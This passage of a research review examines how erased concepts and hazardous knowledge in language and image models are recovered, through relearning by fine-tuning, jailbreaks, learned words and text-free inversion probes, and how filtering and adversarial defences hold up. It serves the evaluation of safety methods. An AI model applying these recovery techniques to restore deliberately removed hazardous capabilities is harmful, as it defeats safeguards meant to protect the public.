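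| Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. All three models recovered most of their lost performance, but general background can help a model work out an answer that the text doesn't state, and a model never trained on the subject might also improve. Relevant, fluent replies also get higher ratings, though they may be wrong. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences.

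Later work has made it less clear what should count as unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two retraining sets, one with the same sentence structure as the forgotten passages and one resembling the test questions. The first restored almost all the forgotten knowledge within about 24 steps, while the second had a much weaker effect. This suggests that a tester who chooses harmless text only by its subject could miss knowledge that text with a similar sentence structure would recover.

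*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the text used for unlearning, so a tester who doesn't know that format may underestimate how much of the knowledge remains in the model. The paper also warns that a tester who trains the model on the retain set may overestimate what remains if that set can itself teach the forgotten material, as a thousand of its passages might have done in Łucki and colleagues' tests.

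One simple precaution is to give the original model the same training as the unlearned ones. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) trained the original Zephyr-7B alongside versions unlearned with RMU, ELM and K-FADE, the paper's own method, for 200 steps with eight passages per step. None of the unlearned versions was robust. K-FADE resisted best when the passages were ordinary encyclopaedia text, but training on related documents undid it too. Training the original model shows how much the training by itself changes a score, but not what the same training would do for a model that lacks the knowledge.

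### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights should look no different from the way they would have looked had the answer been 1949, apart from the usual randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

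I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another.

Nobody can compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so researchers estimate it. They collect independent facts, meaning that none can be guessed from the rest. For example, knowing that the Pac-Man arcade game appeared in 1980 doesn't help a model guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on one group of them, and test it on the others. If retraining on the first group brings back facts in the second, those facts must have come from the weights.

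Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of facts it had learned in pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text): the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from separate subject areas of MMLU, and WMDP questions. Many WMDP questions depend on the same piece of information, so they kept only 785 of 3,260, though they admit that most of the discarded questions were probably fine. In each run they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the model could not recover just by seeing a familiar format again.

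They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Every recovery rate was above 88%.

That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 70%. That is 45 points above guessing, compared with 55 for the original, so about 82% of the original's advantage has returned. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 31%.

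Deeb and Roger also tested facts that no model could have seen, the birth years of people with randomly generated names. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on these facts and then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers fell below 35%. As a control, they took a model that had never learned any of the birth years, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, which confirms that one birth year doesn't reveal another. If the fine-tuned model had known nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35% means that unlearning left it knowing about as little as a model that had never learned them.

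Fine-tuned facts are probably easier to unlearn because of how the model acquired them. In pretraining, a model meets a fact many times, in different wording and beside related facts, over many updates. Fine-tuning adds a fact in a short burst at the end, and earlier research suggests that changes made this way are fairly superficial. An unlearning method applied soon afterwards may only need to reverse that recent change. Removing hazardous knowledge, which models pick up in pretraining, would mean undoing much more. Tests such as TOFU, which use facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, can therefore make a method look more robust than it would be in practice.

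This conclusion rests on a single dataset. In an earlier version of the study, some names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and the researchers could recover the facts with every method. The result changed only after a reviewer asked about the duplicates and the researchers removed them. Hu and colleagues also recovered fine-tuned material from TOFU after light unlearning, so facts learned late are not always easy to remove.

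Other researchers now use the test, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that results should be compared by held-out accuracy after retraining, not by how much accuracy rises. Suppose one method leaves a model scoring 30% and another leaves it scoring 50%, and retraining takes both to 60%. The first model's score rose by 30 points and the second's by only 10, but both ended up with the same amount of recovered knowledge.

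The test can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it may fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, since recovering one fact would leave the others hidden. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C, then unlearned A while preserving B and C, then A and B while preserving C, and finally all three. With this version of RMU, retraining on B restored C but not A. Retraining on A also restored more knowledge of B than retraining on C did, so the test result for B depended on which part was used for retraining. Qian and colleagues think that each stage adds its own mechanism for suppressing answers. If they are right, a low score on the held-out facts can't show that the model has lost them.

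They also found that retraining on raw text recovered more than retraining on multiple-choice questions, by about 5% on average for ordinary RMU and up to 10% for the layered version. In Deeb and Roger's earlier tests, however, multiple-choice questions recovered more than plain statements of the facts. A tester may therefore need to try several forms of text before concluding that a model has lost the knowledge.

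JensUn, a method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), passes this test. The researchers used it to make a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them. On one topic, the model had answered none of 20 questions before retraining, and afterwards it could answer little beyond the facts in the retraining set. A version of NPO designed to resist harmless relearning did much worse. After the researchers retrained it on unrelated questions, its score on the forgotten facts rose from 15% to 58%. The researchers were testing their own method, and Deeb and Roger's experience with the birthdays is a reason to wait until others have repeated the tests.

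The test also needs material that divides into separate facts. It can't show whether a model has lost the ability to write programs, because training a model on some programs makes it better at writing others.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A tester who has a model that was never trained on the material can use retraining data that teach it, because retraining that model shows how much the data teach. The invented figures below are for two models that took the same four-option test after retraining on the same passages. The original model scored 70% before unlearning.

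| Passages of retraining | Erased model (%) | Never-trained model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| 10 | 51 | 27 | 24 |
| 50 | 64 | 30 | 34 |
| 250 | 68 | 38 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 66 | 5 |

Before retraining, the two models are practically equal, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. After 50 passages, the never-trained model has gained 4 points, roughly what that many passages can teach, while the erased model has gained 36. About 32 of those 36 points must come from knowledge the erased model already had, so its weights had kept a large part of it. After 5,000 passages the gap has almost closed because both models have now learned the subject. A tester who looked only at the last row might conclude that the erased model had nothing left to recover, and the erased model's column alone doesn't show how much of the rise was recall.

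If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the erased model's column would resemble the never-trained model's in every row. An erased model that stayed at 28% throughout would need a different explanation, such as severe general damage from unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found several that recovered little for this reason. The versions made with RMU and Adaptive RMU were less damaged and regained 27 and 30 percentage points.

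The comparison also fails if the training settings are poor. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) included a never-trained model as a control in its relearning tests on TOFU. With one common training algorithm, neither the unlearned models nor the control improved, and with another, the training severely damaged every model. Without the control, both experiments would have made unlearning look robust. With better settings, *Distance Is Not Enough* found that data from the forget set recovered much more than indirect substitutes did.

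### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models that had never been trained on hazardous biology. The team, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that were identical except for their training data.

Their filter works in two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model drew up from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget corpus. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, which estimates whether each document is really about the hazardous subjects. The strongest version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The two-stage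 version used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on the WMDP forget corpus. The models remained resistant through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, and the researchers put the improvement at more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not raise their scores on the hazardous questions. The same fine-tuning quickly removed the protection from comparison models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text.

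O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtering caused no apparent net loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, well short of what other models of that size could do. They also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

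The protection ends if someone supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking protected better in this case, because it interferes with the model's use of the text as well as its recall. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

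O'Brien and colleagues also wrote versions of the biology corpus full of wrong information and trained filtered models on them, expecting this to strengthen the protection. Instead, the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. False text can't have taught them the right answers, and the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A score that rises after retraining may therefore reflect recalled knowledge, new knowledge or better guessing. To limit the guessing, the researchers also tested the models on 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and on a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

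### Unlearned and filtered models under the same training

O'Brien and colleagues did not test RMU, but other researchers have retrained RMU models and filtered models in the same way. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU returned to the level of the unfiltered model within 50 steps, after about 13 million tokens of the target material. A strictly filtered model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, seven times as much. This matches the invented table, where the erased model recovers long before a never-trained one learns the subject.

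The size of the gap depends heavily on the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with several filters on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without the flagged documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to learn the subject as the RMU model needed to recover it, and a model trained without the individual flagged tokens needed 13 times as many. Document filtering misses occasional mentions in the documents it keeps, so the first model may have learned some of the subject, which would make RMU look better than it is.

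A filter that removes too much makes the unlearned model look, next to the filtered model, as if it kept more hazardous knowledge than it did. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter also discards documents that only share vocabulary with the hazardous ones. A model that lacks some ordinary biology will learn the hazardous part more slowly than one that lacks only the hazardous part. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that the gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size, so results from small models may understate the gap.

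A model can also learn a subject more slowly than one that was never trained on it. *DETER* (2026) filtered the training data and also worked against learning of the target subject during pretraining. To match the unfiltered baseline on medical papers, these models needed more than twice as much further training as models that had only had their data filtered. The models with only filtered data already lacked knowledge of the subject, so the extra delay must come from the training having made it harder to learn. If an unlearned model recovers more slowly than a never-trained one, testers should consider the same explanation before concluding that the removal was especially thorough.

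### Image generators trained on filtered data

Some image generators have also been trained on filtered data. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that GLIDE's developers left out every picture containing people, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers used a classifier to remove not-safe-for-work images.

Neither makes a good control for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most erasure studies. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, so a difference between the two could come from either change. Suriyakumar and colleagues used version 2.1 as a second model to erase things from. Unsafe content appeared in 15.5% of its pictures after ESD, and then in 78.0% after harmless fine-tuning. They give no figure for the unedited version 2.1, so their results don't measure what filtering achieved. The closest image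 equivalent of the language-model comparison is still Pham and colleagues' small control with handwritten digits, in which they trained one of the two models without the digit 0.

The one direct test of filtering, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), concludes that even a filter that misses nothing gives an image generator limited protection.

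In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text did not overcome the filtering. If an image generator can learn a visual concept from a few pictures, one never trained on the concept will be only slightly behind one that had it erased, and will catch up after very little training. Relearning from pictures of the target is then weak evidence of what the erased generator had kept. The harmless-picture experiments avoid this problem because their pictures don't show the target.

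## How quickly were erased concepts and knowledge recovered?

Most of the recoveries described so far came out within six months of the method they undid. The table shows the time from the month a method first appeared online to the month of the earliest published recovery found. Earlier recoveries may exist, so the true gaps could be shorter but not longer.

| Method and month first posted | Earliest published recovery found | Months between |
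|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (images), March 2023 | Pham and colleagues, learned words, August 2023 | 5 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model (text), October 2023 | Lynch and colleagues, questions, probes and retraining, February 2024 | 4 |
| RMU (text), April 2024 | Li and colleagues, further training, in the paper that introduced RMU | 0 |
| RMU (text), April 2024 | Łucki and colleagues, the earliest found from outside the team, September 2024 | 5 |

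The first version of Pham and colleagues' study covered five methods. UCE came out later in August 2023 and was among the seven methods in the revised version, so it probably lasted less time than Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) before its erased concepts were recovered.

RMU has two rows because different researchers recovered the erased knowledge at different speeds. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, reported the first recovery but did not count it as a failure because they intended RMU for closed models.

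In June 2024, three months after WMDP appeared, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) relearned hazardous knowledge from the same benchmark in a model that had unlearned it by gradient ascent. They reported this in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, the first version of *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. Using 60 unlearning steps instead of 47 made little difference, as the average rating of the model's answers after relearning was 4.86 instead of 5.20.

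### Defences trained against attacks

By late 2023, some researchers were building recovery attacks into the design of their erasure methods. An early example, *Receler* (2023), blocked automatically generated prompts that still made ESD and UCE produce nudity and violence. In 2024, AdvUnlearn (May), RECE (July) and STEREO (August) went further.

AdvUnlearn applies adversarial training, a standard way to make image classifiers harder to fool, to concept erasure. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternate between two steps. The first searches for a slightly altered prompt that makes the current model generate the erased concept. The second trains the model, with ESD's objective, to erase the concept under that prompt too.

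On nudity, the plain version of this cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, a search for adversarial prompts, from 73.24% to 43.48%, but it also worsened image quality, raising FID from 18.18 to 26.48 (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues therefore added a set of ordinary prompts on which the model had to keep matching the original. They also trained the text encoder instead of the denoising network, which made the model more robust with less damage.

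RECE and STEREO also alternate between finding what brings the concept back and erasing it. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) ran RECE's cycle three times for inappropriate content.

The next table shows how these defences performed on Van Gogh's style, as reported in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each figure is the percentage of test pictures that a classifier of 129 painting styles labelled as Van Gogh's. The searched prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk and the learned words from Pham and colleagues' method, both public since 2023. The text-free probe, TINA+, dates from August 2026.

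| Model | Ordinary prompt | Searched prompt | Learned word | Text-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 |

RECE did not withstand either text-based attack, although both had been public for at least nine months when RECE came out. AdvUnlearn withstood searched prompts, the kind of attack it was trained against, but learned words brought the style back in 44% of pictures. STEREO withstood both attacks. In a separate test on three celebrities, five text-based attacks failed every time against STEREO.

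The learned-word column should be read with some caution. ESD scores only 8% there, but Pham and colleagues' human raters had recognised artists' styles in images that ESD models generated from learned words. The two studies used different judges and probably different search settings.

In May 2025, Lu and colleagues used unfinished pictures to recover erased concepts, sometimes from STEREO and more often from RECE. RECE had therefore resisted recovery for no more than ten months, and STEREO for nine if a partial recovery counts. A large recovery from STEREO took until 2026.

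### Probes that do not use text

Running a diffusion model backwards from a picture estimates the noise the model would have generated it from, a technique people already used to edit photographs. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) applied it to erased models with an empty prompt. The paper started from a picture of the erased concept, found the corresponding noise, and tested whether the same erased model would turn that noise back into the concept.

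The backward calculation is approximate, and without a prompt its errors add up until the result no longer shows the concept. TINA corrects each step until it agrees with the exact equation. Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

Five months later, the same team found a serious flaw in this argument. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran TINA on an untrained denoising network with random weights. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. Accurate inversion can preserve enough of the original picture for a network to reproduce it, whether or not the network has learned the concept.

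Their correction uses a quantity they call latent energy, the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the compressed image. As noise goes in, its expected value at step t is

m_t = ᾱ_t ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) D

where z_0 is the clean compressed image, D is how many numbers it contains, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. In Stable Diffusion, the energy along the backward path stayed fairly close to this curve. In the untrained network it moved in the opposite direction. TINA+ penalises paths whose energy falls far below the curve, and its false recovery rate on the untrained network was 0% for both targets.

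TINA+ is therefore better evidence than TINA, but an untrained network is an easy control to pass. A fully trained generator that had never seen Van Gogh would be a more informative control, because general knowledge of painting might be enough to reconstruct one of his pictures from carefully chosen noise. TINA+ also gave similar results for nearly every method, from 60% to 74% on Van Gogh apart from STEREO's 46%, compared with 76% for the original model. Either those edits removed little of the model's knowledge of the style, or much of the recovered style comes from the probe.

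The results for nudity depend heavily on the judge. TINA+ succeeded against STEREO in 97.46% of cases when judged by a common nudity detector, but in 47.5% when judged by a vision-language model. Xiang and colleagues adopted the second judge because the detector often flagged censored or harmless pictures. Even with that judge, TINA+ succeeded about as often on STEREO's model as on the original, unedited one (42.4%). The change of judge also lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success against STEREO from 25.35% to 0%.

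Xiang and colleagues present TINA as the first work to identify the weakness of erasure methods that focus on text, but the idea is older. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* had already recovered erased concepts through the starting noise, and Lu and colleagues had tested inpainting and unfinished pictures. A text-free test with a control for false recoveries came later.

The team that built the probe has since built a defence against it, VisualErase, posted in October 2026. It pairs each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks the concept, then trains the model, both with and without the prompt, to turn a noisy version of the original into the edited copy. On Van Gogh, all seven attacks the team tried, including TINA+, had a success rate of 0%, and FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7.

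Their comparisons of partial versions of the defence are more informative than the main result. TINA+ still succeeded in 66% of cases after training only with the prompt, but in only 2% after training only without it. This fits Lu and colleagues' distinction between avoiding a concept and destroying it, since destruction should change what the model predicts when it has no prompt. It also suggests that TINA+ cannot produce a chosen picture from every trained model. However, the same people designed the defence and the hardest test it faced, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

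### Why recovery came quickly

Tools for recovering erased concepts from image models already existed. Textual inversion, which became the learned-word test, had been public since 2022. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, recovered concepts erased by several 2023 methods by combining several prompts in one picture, a feature some commercial services offered. This required no training or access to the weights.

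Researchers testing language models could likewise draw on years of work on cheap fine-tuning and on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. Łucki and colleagues mostly adapted existing jailbreak techniques. Hu and colleagues used a standard, cheap fine-tuning method and pointed out that someone could do the same through a company's paid fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

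Public code and weights also saved testers time. The ESD team published its code, and Eldan and Russinovich released an unlearned model, as did the WMDP researchers. Most image erasure methods were built for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so an attack written for one could be run on another with little change.

The community is also small, and many of its members work on both attacks and defences. Seven of AdvUnlearn's nine authors had helped build UnlearnDiffAtk, and several had also worked on SalUn, an erasure method. Pham and Marshall, who led the 2023 study of seven methods, proposed erasure by task vectors the following year. Pham later worked with two of ESD's creators on a study that tested both ESD and task vectors. People who know both attacks and defences can find weaknesses sooner, but they may also give too much weight to their own attack. On Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn withstood its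 own group's attack but not an attack that used learned words.

### What a short gap can show

Several recoveries took very little training, which is some evidence that the erasure methods were weak. Ten examples from the retain set restored most of the RMU model's score. That evidence would be just as strong if Łucki and colleagues had published two years later, so the months between a method's publication and the recovery of what it erased are a poor measure of how weak the method was.

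The gap between a method's publication and the first recovery also depends on how much attention the method receives. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* proposed gradient ascent in October 2022, about 20 months before Hu and colleagues undid it on WMDP. That gap is about four times as long as ESD's, but it doesn't show that gradient ascent is more durable, because researchers had less reason to test it on hazardous knowledge before WMDP existed. Similarly, TINA, the earliest recovery from AdvUnlearn found for this report, came 22 months after AdvUnlearn was posted. But the learned-word attack that brings Van Gogh back in 44% of pictures is nine months older than AdvUnlearn, so anyone could have run that test in the first week.

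A long gap between a concept's erasure and its recovery is more meaningful when people have tried to recover the concept. STEREO's resistance to text-based attacks is evidence of strength because other researchers tested it against several attacks that predated it, and it withstood them. That evidence applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, as the text-free probes showed.

Some methods have no recovery date because nobody has tested them properly. Xiang and colleagues chose the twelve methods in the TINA+ study partly by whether their code was public and their results could be reproduced. That rule is reasonable, but it excludes every method whose code is private. Researchers also often try only the older tests on new methods. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) call STEREO the state of the art in robustness and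 describe the earlier tests with inpainting and unfinished pictures. They tested their own method's robustness only on nudity, with UnlearnDiffAtk and learned words. That is defensible for a paper mainly about protecting neighbouring concepts, but it leaves open how their method would fare against a text-free probe.

In the first table, outside recoveries came after four or five months in both fields, but three pairs are too few to establish a common rate. The recoveries also differ in kind. Pham and colleagues got erased models to draw recognisable pictures, while Lynch and colleagues mainly showed that the Harry Potter model had kept knowledge its original evaluation missed. Łucki and colleagues restored multiple-choice scores, which does not show that the model could give anyone useful help. The longer gaps in the second round come only from image models, and part of the delay was the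 time needed to build a text-free probe that did not also "recover" pictures from an untrained network.

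## Is erasing a visual concept the same task as erasing a skill?

If an image model can paint in Van Gogh's style again after erasure, the erased concept itself has returned. A recovered WMDP score is only indirect evidence that a language model has regained the skills that worry people, meaning the ability to carry out a dangerous task from start to finish.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge is usually local, such as a single fact, while capabilities emerge when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. They also rank targets by how hard it is to trace them to training data. Individual training examples are the easiest to trace, general knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and two kinds of target are hardest: knowledge whose danger depends on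 who uses it, and abilities that no particular example taught. A painter's style fits somewhere in the middle of this ranking, while a hazardous skill belongs at the hard end.

### Van Gogh and sourdough

Erasing a visual concept is a different task from erasing a skill. Suppose one developer wants an image generator to lose Van Gogh's style, and another wants a language model to lose the ability to teach sourdough baking. Sourdough rises with wild yeast from a starter, a mixture of flour and water that the baker feeds regularly.

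| | Van Gogh's style | Baking sourdough |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to go | The link between his name and the style, the combination of thick swirling strokes with his colours, his famous paintings, and other descriptions that lead to them | How to make and feed a starter, the proportions of flour, water and salt, the order and timing of the steps, how to tell when the dough is ready, and how to rescue a bad loaf |
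| What the edit might damage | Munch and other painters with similar brushwork, the texture of oil paint, sunflowers and night skies | Other breads, beer and yoghurt, the biology of yeast and bacteria, and food safety |
| How to check | Look at some pictures | Ask questions, have bakers read the instructions, or give the model to beginners and see what they bake |
| How a user could return it | Supply a painting | Paste in a recipe |

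Everything in the first row for Van Gogh appears in a single picture, but no single answer contains all the sourdough items. A model could lose several of those items and still be useful to a baker.

The developer erasing sourdough also has to decide whether to erase facts about yeast. If the model retains the fact that wild yeast lives on flour and produces gas as it feeds, it can infer roughly how to make a starter. Without that fact, it can't answer a school biology question. The problem is milder when erasing Van Gogh's style. His paintings have features in common with Munch's, but a model that can paint like Munch can't necessarily paint like Van Gogh.

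### Judging the result

Anyone who knows Van Gogh's work can tell at a glance whether a picture is in his style, and a classifier can check thousands of pictures. Both make mistakes, as Xiang and colleagues found in their nudity tests, but people can look at the same pictures to see which judgment is more accurate.

A bread recipe can read well and still make bad bread, so testing it takes an experienced baker or an oven. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for dangerous biology by following them, so researchers rely on proxies such as WMDP.

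Even the form of a question can change the result, because a model that can't produce an answer may still recognise it. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 topics, ranging from Harry Potter to the Second World War, one at a time from two small language models. They asked each test question in both open and multiple-choice form. After unlearning with RMU, Google's Gemma-2-2B correctly answered 7.3% of the open questions and 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones, where guessing would give 25%.

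The danger of an answer also depends on what the reader already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model to explain the parts they don't understand. The model might also supply one missing detail that is harmless by itself. A tester who doesn't know what the user already has can't tell whether the answer is dangerous.

Erasing a skill is therefore much harder to verify than erasing a style. This doesn't by itself make a skill harder to erase, but it makes it harder for developers to improve their methods, because they can't easily see whether a change has worked.

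### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model that answers questions well gives people a skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a virology workflow. The researchers gave them objectives and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no training beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using language models.

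The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks, and models of that generation had outperformed experts on some of them.

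The language models did help with parts of the work. Of the participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with language models also succeeded about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

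Several things seem to have limited how much the models' knowledge helped participants. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, so although participants who used them requested materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may teach laboratory technique better than text does. Novices may also have missed wrong answers or failed to ask good follow-up questions.

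Language models could still have an effect that the trial missed. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newer models might also help more than the mid-2025 models tested, and better-trained users might benefit more. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help an expert.

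A benchmark score can't replace a direct test of a skill. When RMU lowers a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to 30%, the drop doesn't show how many novices would now fail at a task they could have completed with the original model. To measure that directly, researchers would have to give one group the original model and another the unlearned one. If 6% of people finished the task with the original model and 3% with the unlearned one, the usual formula gives about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

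Image erasure needs no such trial because the generator produces the finished picture, and the user needs no skill beyond writing a prompt. In the laboratory trial, the language model could only advise, and a person had to do the work.

### How much has to go

Specifying a style seems to take very little information. A learned word embedding of 768 numbers was often enough to bring back a painter's erased style, whereas training on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not bring O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models up to the level of unfiltered models on hazardous biology.

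The contrast is smaller than those figures suggest. A learned word can be short because the model can already paint, and such words worked much worse for film characters that were rare or absent in its training data. But a model with broad knowledge of general biology apparently still has a lot to learn to acquire the hazardous part, so the difference in size is probably real.

A larger target is harder to erase completely because the developer has to find all of its parts, but it may be easier to disable. A skill made of consecutive steps fails if any step fails. That may be why over half the participants in each group of the trial could grow cells but only about one in twenty completed the sequence.

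Suppose making sourdough takes five steps, and a beginner with a good model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the beginner produces a proper loaf about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the developer erases only what the model knows about one step, and the beginner's success at that step falls to 20%, the overall rate drops to about 8%. Erasing part of a style doesn't have the same effect, because a picture with half of Van Gogh's features can still look a lot like a Van Gogh.

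Erasing one step protects only while that step is hard to find elsewhere. A beginner who finds a video about starters returns to 33%. The participants' preference for YouTube suggests that people will look for such help, and for many tasks they will find it.

The model might also fill in a missing step itself, so a developer can't rely on the step staying missing. If it does stay missing from the weights, a larger target has the advantage that restoring it takes more training.

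### What the target shares with things worth keeping

Erasing a visual concept and erasing a skill both damage neighbouring concepts. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that an image model's representations of "man" and "woman" overlap heavily, because both involve faces and bodies. Erasing "man" therefore makes the model worse at drawing women.

Suslik and colleagues measured the equivalent damage in language models by asking about similar topics, such as other fantasy novels after erasing Harry Potter. The table gives the percentage of open questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, averaged over the 18 erased topics. CRISP finds features that respond to the topic and trains the model to suppress them. EMBER, the researchers' own addition, removes the topic-related part from the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic.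 The first row is a control that adds random noise to the same embeddings.

| Edit | Erased topics | Similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 30.7 | 78.4 |
| RMU | 7.3 | 46.0 |
| RMU with EMBER | 12.0 | 63.8 |
| CRISP | 2.1 | 41.9 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 10.1 | 69.1 |

RMU and CRISP suppressed the erased topics most thoroughly on these questions, but the model then answered fewer than half the questions on similar topics. Adding EMBER preserved many more of the similar topics but also brought back some of the erased material. This resembles the pattern in image models, where the methods that were hardest to reverse also did the most damage elsewhere.

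The Harry Potter novels resemble other fantasy novels in the way that Van Gogh's paintings resemble Munch's, but nobody can work out the plot of one novel from another. A hazardous skill also resembles other skills, but it depends on ordinary science that the developer wants to keep. A model that keeps this science may be able to derive some of what the developer erased.

Barez and colleagues argue that one of the main limits of unlearning for safety is that a model may rebuild erased chemical or cybersecurity capabilities by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept. For example, it might work out how to attack software from basic programming concepts. They also worry that a model could find a different route to the same result. Many descriptions of Van Gogh's style lead to one look, but a skill such as making bread can be done in many ways, and erasing one recipe leaves the others.

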